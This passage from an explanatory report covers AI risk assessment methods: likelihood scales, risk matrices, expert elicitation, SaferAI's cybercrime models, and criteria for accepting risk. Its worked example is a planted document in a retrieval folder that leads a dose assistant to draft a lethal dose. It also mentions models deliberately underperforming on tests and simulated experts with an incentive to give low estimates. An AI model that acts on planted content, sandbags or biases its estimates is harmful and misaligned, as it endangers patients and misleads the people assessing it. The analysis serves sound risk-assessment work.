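| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

LL-0 is for outcomes that are impossible or nearly so, with a probability of one in a trillion or less. No level covers probabilities between one in a trillion and one in 100 million. Rounding these up to LL-1 would be cautious.

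Each likelihood level comes with everyday examples to help assessors calibrate their judgement, but several are in the wrong band. A straight flush in poker (about one in 70,000) is listed under LL-5 and four of a kind (about one in 4,000) under LL-4, but the two should be swapped. Seven heads in a row has a probability of one in 128, which is LL-6, not LL-7. These errors are easy to correct, but an assessor who relies on the current examples could be wrong by a factor of ten.

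To estimate the likelihood of a whole path, the assessor breaks it into steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. In a simple case of misuse,

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

An assessor can use any kind of evidence to judge how likely a step is. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it.

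For each path, the assessor logs the steps, the main assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, the chosen levels, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. In a team, assessors first make independent estimates. If these differ widely, they compare their reasoning and may revise their estimates, and the team then uses the highest one that remains. The final report card likewise shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects, not the average.

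Using the maximum score guards against wishful thinking, but a more thorough team will tend to report more risk just because it examined more paths. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if their assessments were about equally thorough. The workbook records which version of the assessment the team carried out, which helps in making this comparison.

### One scenario through the method

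Suppose the dose assistant consults a shared folder of drug guidance. The assessors want to know how likely it is that a planted document will kill a patient at one hospital within a year. They might estimate the steps like this (the figures are invented):

| Step | Level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants a document that recommends a lethal dose | LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| The assistant uses it in a draft, if it is in the folder | LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 |
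| The dose gets past the pharmacist and kills the patient, if the assistant drafts it | LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |

Multiplying the lower ends gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001, and multiplying the upper ends gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The assessors know each step to within a factor of ten, so they know the result only to within a factor of a thousand. The likelihood level could be anywhere from LL-4 to LL-6. One death is HSL-1, so the risk level is between 1 and 3, and a cautious team would choose 3.

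Even a risk level of 3 is too low, because the last step is scored too low. Pharmacists missed 5% of the errors in the earlier test, so LL-7 is right for a single draft. But the document would stay in the folder and could spoil every draft for that drug. If it spoiled 20 drafts and the pharmacists' misses were independent, the chance that they would miss at least one error would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to allow for such repeated opportunities. This raises the last step to LL-8, the top of the overall range to one in ten, and the risk level to 4.

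Now suppose the company lets the assistant read only documents that the chief pharmacist has signed, and the assessors judge that this makes a successful planting ten times less likely. The likelihood level of the first step falls to LL-6, and the risk level falls to 3. But a tenfold improvement doesn't always lower the risk level, because for a single death LL-8 and LL-7 both give a risk level of 4.

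### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, uses a simpler formula. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define risk in terms of likelihood, severity and controllability, though their formula calls the last one observability:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 ("very low probability") to 4 ("high probability"). The other four are each scored 0.5, 1 or 2, and a higher score is worse. A hazard with the lowest scores gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and one with the highest gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

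The formula measures severity as the sum of duration and speed of onset, so it leaves out how much harm the hazard does. Suppose a lethal overdose from the dose assistant has a very low probability (1), is permanent (2), has a rapid onset (1), is hard to detect (1) and occurs at random (2). It scores 1 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 9. Frequent, momentary freezes of the assistant's screen might score 4 for frequency, 0.5 for duration, 2 for onset, 0.5 for detectability and 2 for predictability, for a total of 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 25. A fault that kills a thousand patients would also score the same as one that kills a single patient if their timing, frequency and observability were alike.

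Safeguards lower the score that the formula produces, but the size of the reduction depends on judgements that outsiders can't check. In a template from Simkin and colleagues, the risk score for disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after a developer blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds an invisible watermark. The formula can't produce 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. For those three controls to reduce the score from 48 to 5, the frequency would have to fall from "high" to "very low". Simkin and colleagues don't attach numerical ranges to these words, so nobody can tell how large a reduction in frequency the developer would need to demonstrate.

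Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that risk thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions.

NVIDIA's document applies from August 2025, and no later version appears to have replaced it. It is one of the twelve published policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Simkin and colleagues wrote in it that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models. That statement may be out of date, because NVIDIA (2026) describes its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, released that June, as "frontier-scale". The two descriptions may still be compatible, because the document counts a model as frontier only if it exceeds the most advanced models in existence.

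### When a matrix gets the order wrong

The risk analyst Tony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, published his objections in 2008. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his proof that only matrices built according to certain rules rank risks in roughly the same order as a calculation would, though people tend to assume that any matrix does.

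A very small matrix is enough to show the problem. Let probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, and call each of them "high" above 0.5 and "low" below it:

| | Probability | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.55 (high) | 0.55 (high) | high/high | 0.30 |
| Risk B | 0.48 (low) | 0.98 (high) | low/high | 0.47 |

A ranks above B, although B's expected loss is more than 50% larger. A company that followed this ranking and had money to fix only one of them would fix the wrong one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes another of Cox's examples, in which an older version of the US military chart similarly ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

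Adding levels makes such errors smaller on a scale with equal steps, but the errors can be huge on a scale where each level is many times wider than the last. In the table from Wisakanto and colleagues' method, for example, a scenario with a one in 50 chance of killing 25 people is LL-7 and HSL-2, which gives a risk level of 5. One with a one in 12,500 chance of killing 3 million people is LL-4 and HSL-4, which gives a risk level of 4. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 in the first case and 240 in the second. People may reasonably want risk levels to give catastrophes more weight than expected deaths alone would, and that would be a reason to put the second scenario above the first.

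According to Cox, risk matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many lists of AI hazards probably fit this pattern, with frequent small errors and a few very unlikely disasters.

### Why multiplying levels is a mistake

A more basic problem with priority numbers is that they multiply ratings that are usually ordinal. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 is worse than a 3, but the size of the difference is undefined. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well as labels, but switching to them can change which of two products is larger.

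Suppose risk X has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5 on five-level scales, while risk Y scores 3 for both. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 10 for X and 9 for Y, so X ranks higher. Relabelling the five levels 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 keeps them in the same order but changes the scores to 2 × 7 = 14 for X and 5 × 5 = 25 for Y. Y now ranks higher, although neither risk has changed.

The practice is still widespread. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk management software, points to an example matrix in safety guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. The matrix's scores would make a "remote" and "hazardous" risk exactly twice as bad as an "improbable" and "major" one.

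Levels with numerical ranges allow proper arithmetic. If each likelihood level is ten times the one below, the level numbers work like logarithms, and assessors can combine two independent steps by adding the number of levels each is below certainty. For example, a step with a chance of about one in ten followed by another with a chance of about one in a hundred gives a combined chance of about one in a thousand. Assessors who calculate with the ranges themselves, as in the planted-document scenario, avoid the problem of treating ranks as quantities. NVIDIA's formula has this problem because it multiplies frequency scores, which have no ranges, by other ranks.

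### Would two assessors agree?

Cox also pointed out that assessors have to interpret the categories, so two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. Defining the categories as numerical bands reduces that problem, but it makes a simple count of matching levels a poor measure of agreement. If one band covers probabilities from 1 to 10 in 1,000, two assessors who estimate the probability of a failure at 0.9 and 1.1 in 1,000 almost agree but choose different bands. Two others who estimate it at 1.1 and 9.9 in 1,000 choose the same band, even though their estimates differ by a factor of nine.

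There is little evidence on whether assessments of AI hazards are consistent. Wisakanto and colleagues leave that question to future studies and acknowledge that risk levels for unprecedented events may not be perfectly reproducible. People find it hard to tell one very low probability from another, and the examples in the workbook may anchor their estimates. Experts who reviewed the method wanted assessors to do calibration exercises first. Discussion within a team will probably bring its members' estimates closer together, but members with the same gaps in knowledge can agree on a wrong estimate.

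### The case for scoring anyway

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who accepts that risk matrices have many limitations, argues that they keep a workshop on track and promote discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to decide what to examine next. It is weaker when a company uses the rating to accept a risk, because the people exposed to that risk weren't in the workshop.

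Wisakanto and colleagues have a better defence, which is that a developer will have to rely on judgement anyway, so it should do so in a form that others can challenge. If an expert says only that a poisoning is "unlikely", a critic has little to argue with. In the planted-document scenario, a critic could argue that one in ten is too low for the first step because hundreds of contractors can write to the folder. The team would then have to change the estimate or defend it.

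The team can also use the log for a sensitivity check, changing one assumption at a time to see which ones affect the decision. Suppose the company accepts nothing above level 3, so the scenario with signed documents is just within the limit. If the signing system made no difference, the level would go back to 4 and the company would have to reject the risk. If pharmacists missed 10% of errors instead of 5%, the last step would stay at LL-8 and the decision wouldn't change. The company should therefore spend its next week testing the signing system rather than the pharmacists.

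None of this makes the estimates correct, since a team can carefully log its reasons for a figure that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort the results, and Ziosi and colleagues add that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI still lets developers report a risk as a single word such as "moderate", as a cell in a matrix, or as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. A range is the most useful to a critic, because "moderate" would not show whether the top of the planted-document range was one in ten or one in a thousand.

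## How do experts and scenario models estimate probabilities without failure records?

The ranges in the planted-document scenario were invented. A real developer can get them through structured expert elicitation, a procedure for collecting estimates from people who know the subject and recording how unsure they are. Risk analysts often combine it with a scenario model, which breaks a rare event into steps that are easier to judge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces such models back to the nuclear and aerospace industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure from the chances of the smaller events that could lead to one.

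### Putting the question to experts

One widely used procedure is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can change their answers after hearing one another's reasons. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it for AI risks. For the dose assistant, it might work like this:

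1. The organisers define the quantity. "How reliable are pharmacists?" is too vague. "Of every 1,000 drafts with a lethal dose that reach a pharmacist on a night shift, how many will the pharmacist approve?" has a definite answer, even if nobody knows it.
2. They train the experts, who may know a great deal about drugs but have little practice with probabilities. The experts do short exercises with known answers. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges they call "80% certain" will contain the right answer.
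3. Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They also write down their reasons. Asking for these four things separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.
4. The experts discuss their answers with a facilitator. One might point out that the pharmacist's screen doesn't show the patient's weight, which the others had assumed it did.
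5. The experts privately revise their estimates, and the organisers combine them.

The last step is to combine the experts' estimates, and the choice of method can change the result a lot. If three experts put a probability at one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in ten, the ordinary average is 0.037, most of which comes from the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.01. Neither method is correct in general, so the organisers should choose one before they see the estimates.

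Experts can also use rounds like these to estimate the probability of a whole outcome, as 272 experts did for AI catastrophes in the Delphi study mentioned earlier. A government could use the study's results to set priorities, but a developer could do much less with them, because a single probability for the whole outcome isn't broken down into steps that a safeguard could act on.

### Why a chain of estimates needs ranges

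Imagine that criminals want to steal the dose assistant's patient records from a hospital and demand a ransom. The experts estimate the probability of each step, given that the steps before it have succeeded:

| Step | Estimate | Half the estimate | Double the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a staff member's login | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Reach the server that holds the records | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
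| Copy the records before anyone notices | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Get the hospital to pay | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| All four | 0.03 | about 0.002 | 0.48 |

An error of a factor of two is small for this kind of judgement. But if all four estimates are wrong by that much in the same direction, the true probability could be as low as one in 500 or as high as nearly one in two, a range that readers wouldn't see if a report gave only the 3%.

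Extreme results are more likely when the errors share a cause. Suppose the true value of each step is equally likely to be half or double its estimate. If the four errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel out, and the result will be between 0.0075 and 0.12 seven times out of eight. If they all have the same cause, the result will always be either 0.002 or 0.48, and the average will rise from about 0.07 to 0.24. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the errors are unrelated will give a range that is too narrow and an average that is too low.

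With AI, errors in estimating different steps probably have shared causes. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. An expert who underestimates such a model is likely to underestimate it at several steps.

The steps can also depend on one another. Criminals who have already reached the server are probably more skilled than average, or have picked a badly protected hospital. The estimate for the third step should apply to those criminals and the hospitals they chose. An expert who instead imagines a typical attempt at a typical hospital will give too low a figure.

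### The SaferAI method

SaferAI, the nonprofit where Murray and colleagues developed their method, published it in December 2025. It has six steps.

The analysts first choose scenarios by listing types of attacker, target and attack, then picking combinations that are realistic, have happened before, and might become worse with AI. The cyber domain had 560 possible combinations, far too many to model.

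Next, they break each scenario into four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They split the probability of success further into the steps of the attack, as in the ransom example. Smaller steps are easier to judge and to match with test results. But splitting can miss routes that nobody has listed, which an expert judging the whole stage can allow for.

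The third step is to estimate a baseline, meaning the risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. The analysts derive it from crime statistics and past cases, and an expert in the field reviews it. To test such reviews, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, though planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

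Fourth, the analysts pick an indicator of what an AI model can do, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They rank its tasks by difficulty and choose about five. Fifth, they ask experts to estimate each factor, assuming attackers had full access to a model that could solve a given task, and every easier one, more than nine times in ten. The analysts then join the answers into a curve that relates benchmark results to risk.

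This curve makes the method attractive early in development. A new model has no record of causing harm, but its developer can run a benchmark on it before release and read an estimate off the curve. The curve is still a set of expert judgements, because no data connect success on a test task with success in a real attack.

The final step combines the experts' estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible results. Because each run uses a single expert, the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about every step stay together. The simulation therefore captures some of the shared error described above, but not mistakes that all the experts make.

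Because the factors multiply, increases that look moderate individually can add up to a large rise in expected damage. If 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has a 3% chance of causing $200,000 in damage, the expected damage is $6 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups by 25%, attempts per group by 20%, the chance of success by 50% and the damage per success by 20%, the expected damage would rise to $16.2 million a year, 2.7 times the baseline.

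### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, using two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The paper's estimates for "current" AI refer to October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of Cybench and the best system on BountyBench could solve 12.5%. Models have improved since, so its estimates no longer describe current risk.

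| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated risk with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Phishing (deceptive emails), then altering an invoice | Up, with the largest rise of the nine |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Stealing data with bought passwords | Up |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium firms | Phishing for logins to sell | Up |
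| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, telecoms, retailers | Flooding a service with traffic | Up |
| About ten people with about $1 million | Firms with 75–250 staff | Ransomware, average ransom about $100,000 | Up |
| About ten people with about $1 million | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Ransomware, average ransom about $1 million | Down |
| Leading cyber institution | Power company with about 500,000 customers | Local blackouts | Up |
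| Leading cyber institution | Power company with 7–9 million customers | Blackout for about 1 million customers | Up |
| Top unit of a leading state | Large weapons and aerospace contractor | Stealing designs | Down |

The estimated risk was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI raised the risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because attackers who try more often are more likely to get caught.

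The phishing result, which was the largest increase, needs particular caution because the benchmarks barely cover that scenario. Neither tests how well a model can deceive people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a suitable benchmark and advise against using any of their exact figures to make decisions for now. They see more value in the comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI helps most.

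The nine models also leave out safeguards. They assume that attackers can use everything the AI is able to do, since determined people still get past the protections on leading AI systems. To estimate residual risk, the developer would need to factor in how often its safeguards fail to stop an attacker. In the small example above, AI added $10.2 million a year. If the safeguards prevented 80% of that misuse, about $2 million would remain. The model can therefore show the value of a safeguard that makes harm rarer, which a severity ranking cannot. But $2 million would be too low if the blocked attackers switched to another company's AI.

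### Simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues told the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

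They also had the simulated experts estimate the ransomware scenario, so that they could compare the two groups:

| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of individual steps | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% apart |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk due to AI | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |
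| Spread of opinion | Narrower |

The simulated and human experts' totals therefore differed widely even though their probabilities were close. If the simulated experts' figures for two of the quantities are each 70% lower, that alone reduces the product to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human figure, a more than tenfold difference. Unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 1, estimates of the number of attackers and the amount of damage have no upper limit.

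If the simulated experts' estimates were also too low in the other scenarios, the nine models understate the effect of AI. The human experts' estimates may also have been too high. Their average total was above the middle half of their own distribution because a few very large values pulled it up.

The human panel's estimates also had problems. Experts have a reason to be less certain when their estimates are far from the group's, so Murray and colleagues checked whether they gave wider ranges in those cases. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

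The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI. They may also have produced the two decreases in the table partly by accident. Murray and colleagues used a formula that estimates the mean of a quantity from its lowest, most likely and highest values:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A baseline with a lowest value of 0, a most likely value of 1 and a highest value of 20 has a mean of 4. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 1.5 but lowers the highest to 3, the mean falls to 1.5, even though the expert thinks that AI makes things worse. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. They also argued that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That may be true, but the decreases in the mean are weak evidence for it.

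### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events or conditions, with arrows from each one to those it directly affects. Each has a table showing how its probability depends on the items with arrows leading to it. Analysts use these networks to represent how steps depend on each other and to update estimates when new evidence arrives.

Go back to the first two steps of the ransom example, and say that half of all hospitals have weak security. At a weak hospital, criminals have a 0.9 chance of getting a login and then a 0.9 chance of reaching the server. At a well-protected one, both chances are 0.1. Across all hospitals, each step has an average probability of 0.5, so an analyst who treated the steps as independent would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The right answer is

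0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

In the network, "weak security" has an arrow to both steps, which gives the correct figure. Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities. If criminals have obtained a login, the probability that the hospital has weak security rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that they will reach the server rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using these networks to set limits on AI risk. They found that many companies' limits for cyber risk rely only on tests of what a model can do, or on a narrow set of attacks, with little evidence connecting them to harm. A network could combine such tests with information about attackers, victims and defences to produce a probability that a developer or regulator could compare with a limit. Crossing the limit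 might trigger an audit or a pause in release. They work through a phishing example but do not propose a particular limit.

The probability tables in a Bayesian network are hard to fill in. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show defenders responding to an attack and attackers then changing their tactics.

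### Which approach to use

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares the two proposals and draws on a workshop with 22 experts. People behind both proposals wrote it together, so it is well informed but not independent.

SaferAI and the threshold proposal both use Bayesian networks and differ mainly in what they cover. SaferAI models a particular kind of attack in detail, with each step depending on the previous one and on the AI's benchmark results. This shows where a defence would help most. The threshold proposal gives up some of this detail to represent the wider system, including defences, so it suits decisions about whether the overall risk has crossed a limit.

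Many of the workshop's participants thought the field would need several models rather than one. Weather forecasters already average the results of different models, giving more weight to those with better records. Jackson and colleagues suggest that even models that give very different estimates of total risk can be useful if they agree on which safeguard reduces risk most. That agreement helps a developer choose between safeguards, but not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on the total.

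Adding detail doesn't necessarily make a model better. Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, which is rarely justified, but estimating all those relationships from poor data could add more error than it removes. Several participants doubted that very detailed models were worth building with the data available.

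### Can anyone check the estimates?

The most serious objection is that nobody can check the estimates against actual outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with years of floods, but the AI catastrophes scenario models describe have not occurred. Even for ordinary cybercrime, victims often don't report attacks, sources disagree about the damage, and reports rarely record whether the attackers used AI.

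Analysts can check parts of a risk model instead. In an uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI model and others no access, then compare how well they do at a task. SaferAI plans to publish predictions before such studies and compare them with the results. One of its ransomware models predicts a large increase in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve every BountyBench task. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large, so if it doesn't appear once AI reaches that level, something in the risk model is wrong.

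Numerical estimates can be shown to be wrong, and this is also the best reply to the charge of false precision. Critics are right that a figure like "$16.2 million" suggests knowledge nobody has if it comes without a range. But a claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hardly more honest, and nobody could ever show it to be false. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* attributes most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to incomplete knowledge. Estimates can reflect this with a wide range.

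Ranges don't account for missing scenarios. SaferAI's method favours attacks that have happened before and omits entirely new ones, so adding up the estimates for the nine scenarios would give a figure closer to a minimum than to the total risk. Jackson and colleagues conclude that such models are better for comparing safeguards than for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper limit on the risk.

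There are other reasons to expect the estimates to be too low. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, and people find it hard to allow for a rare attack that does a thousand times the usual damage. The tests may also underestimate the AI, because testers didn't bring out its full abilities or because it deliberately performed badly. Every scenario relies on the test results, so Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others if analysts include it. Some omissions push the estimates up instead, such as leaving out improved defences and safeguards that keep attackers from using the AI.

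The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well, and a single scenario can take up to a month of their time. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events accurately, might replace some of these experts. But nobody has established whether superforecasters can judge something as technical as how much a model would help with one step of a cyberattack.

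Simulated experts are cheap and always available, but they are themselves language models, so they may share the blind spots of the systems they assess. A sufficiently capable model might also have an incentive to give a low estimate. Murray and colleagues reply that simulated experts only need to match human forecasters to be useful, since they would make it possible to assess far more scenarios. The evidence so far doesn't establish that they match human forecasters. In a review of recent work, Jackson and colleagues cite Selby and others, who found that language models favour well-documented subjects and that different models give inconsistent answers. ForecastBench, a project that compares forecasts by people and AI systems, had not yet tested the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

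Jackson and colleagues recommend combining simulated experts with human oversight and testing them much more thoroughly. A developer can do some of that testing itself. Before the dose assistant's next trial with planted errors, the company could have its human and simulated panels each estimate how many errors the pharmacists will miss, then see within weeks which estimate was closer.

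## By what criteria can a risk of uncertain probability be accepted?

Even with a perfect estimate of a risk, a company would still have to decide whether to accept it. Suppose everyone agreed that the dose assistant would kill one patient every ten years at a particular hospital. People could still disagree about whether that was acceptable, because they put different values on the time it saves or on the cost of making it safer. Unlike estimating a risk, which is a question of fact, accepting one is a decision about values, and somebody has to be entitled to make it.

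Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, identify three value judgements behind any limit on risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make these judgements, since most of the people at risk are outside the company.

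Developers should set the criteria before estimating the risk, so that the estimate doesn't influence the criteria. But doing so also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors could estimate different steps of a scenario, so that none of them controls the overall estimate.

When the probability is uncertain, the criterion also has to specify which estimate to compare with the limit. If the risk could be anywhere from 0.01 to 5 in a million and the limit is one in a million, the best estimate might pass while the upper end fails. A company that hasn't chosen an estimate in advance can pick whichever one gives the answer it wants.

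### A case to compare them

If the company's tests have shown that fewer than one in 10,000 of the assistant's drafts contain a lethal dose, and its pharmacists miss 5% of these, then at most five drafts in a million would lead to a lethal dose. The true rate could be far lower.

A hospital that needs 200,000 drafts a year is deciding whether to use the assistant. Assume that every lethal dose kills, so the upper limit is one death a year. The hospital's existing process causes about two such deaths per million prescriptions, or 0.4 a year. Its doctors expect the assistant to prevent three deaths a year by getting drugs to patients sooner. A second pharmacist would cost €400,000 a year and catch half of the errors that the first one misses. (All these figures are invented.)

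### A numerical limit

The simplest criterion is a maximum probability for a given harm. In US aviation, the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats the annual risk of death to a member of the public from a plant's operation as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

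This criterion needs an estimate of the probability, or at least an upper limit on it. If the hospital accepts no more than one lethal dose per million drafts, the assistant fails, because the evidence shows only that the rate is no higher than five per million. The true rate may be low enough, but nobody has shown that it is.

The limit must also specify which dangers it covers. US regulators used to set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum. A company that divided the same dangers into ten categories and kept the limit of 30 in a million for each would allow itself more than three times as much total risk as the original three limits did.

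Choosing the limit is harder still. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, and the limits for large accidents are inconsistent. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the UK's limit for transporting dangerous substances is a yearly probability of one in 10,000. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

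Some of these differences reflect a deliberate aversion to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is

maximum yearly probability = 0.00001 / N²

One rule for accepting risk allows an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 people only once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times less likely. An AI developer worried about rare catastrophes could adopt the same kind of rule, but would need reliable estimates of extremely small probabilities.

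### As far as possible, or as far as is reasonable

A company can also accept whatever risk is left once it has reduced the risk as far as possible. It can apply this criterion without knowing the probability, because it only has to ask whether another safeguard is available, but one nearly always is. The hospital could hire a second pharmacist, then a third, and then a specialist for each ward. It could also stop using the assistant for dangerous drugs.

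Medical device makers have already had to decide how far to reduce risk. In 2010 the European Commission objected to the version of ISO 14971 then in force because it allowed manufacturers to consider cost. The European edition was changed to require manufacturers to reduce risk as far as possible, regardless of cost. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the organisations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document, so manufacturers still weighed costs, but where nobody could check their reasoning.

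A less demanding rule, from British health and safety law of 1974, is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Regulators usually combine it with two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it, and the company needn't do more about a risk below the lower limit. In between, it has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics call the rule vague, and some think it makes companies too cautious.

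Under ALARP, a company can stop adding safeguards at a defined point, but finding that point requires knowing how much risk each safeguard removes. Suppose the assistant's risk falls between the two limits, and the hospital considers anything up to €10 million per death prevented to be proportionate. If the assistant would cause one death a year, a second pharmacist would prevent half a death a year, at €800,000 per death prevented, so the hospital must hire one. If the true rate is a hundred times lower, the cost is €80 million per death prevented, and the hospital doesn't have to. Whether the safeguard is clearly required or clearly excessive therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows. The cautious choice is to use the upper limit of that probability, which here means hiring the pharmacist.

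### No worse than what exists

People already accept the risk of ordinary prescribing, so the hospital might accept an assistant that is no more dangerous. US nuclear regulators reasoned similarly when they compared nuclear power with coal. This approach is appealing because nobody has to decide how much a life is worth.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects that developers cannot measure whether a system is safer than a human driver when they first deploy it. The comparison takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so "safer than a human" is only a prediction at first release. He also objects that a better average can hide a transfer of risk. A car that saved many passengers but killed more pedestrians might reduce deaths overall, and pedestrians would still have good reason to complain.

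Both objections apply to the dose assistant. The existing process causes two deaths per million prescriptions, and the assistant might cause anything from almost none to five. To bring that upper limit down to two with the same pharmacists, the company would have to show that fewer than one draft in 25,000 is lethal, which takes about 75,000 drafts without a lethal error. This is feasible, unlike the equivalent test for cars, partly because the pharmacist catches most of the errors. But the assistant could still be better than doctors for adults and worse for children.

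The comparison works much better for common, minor errors. If doctors get one prescription in a hundred wrong, about 300 drafts without an error are enough to show that the assistant is no worse. A company could learn early that its product makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, while knowing very little about whether it causes fewer deaths.

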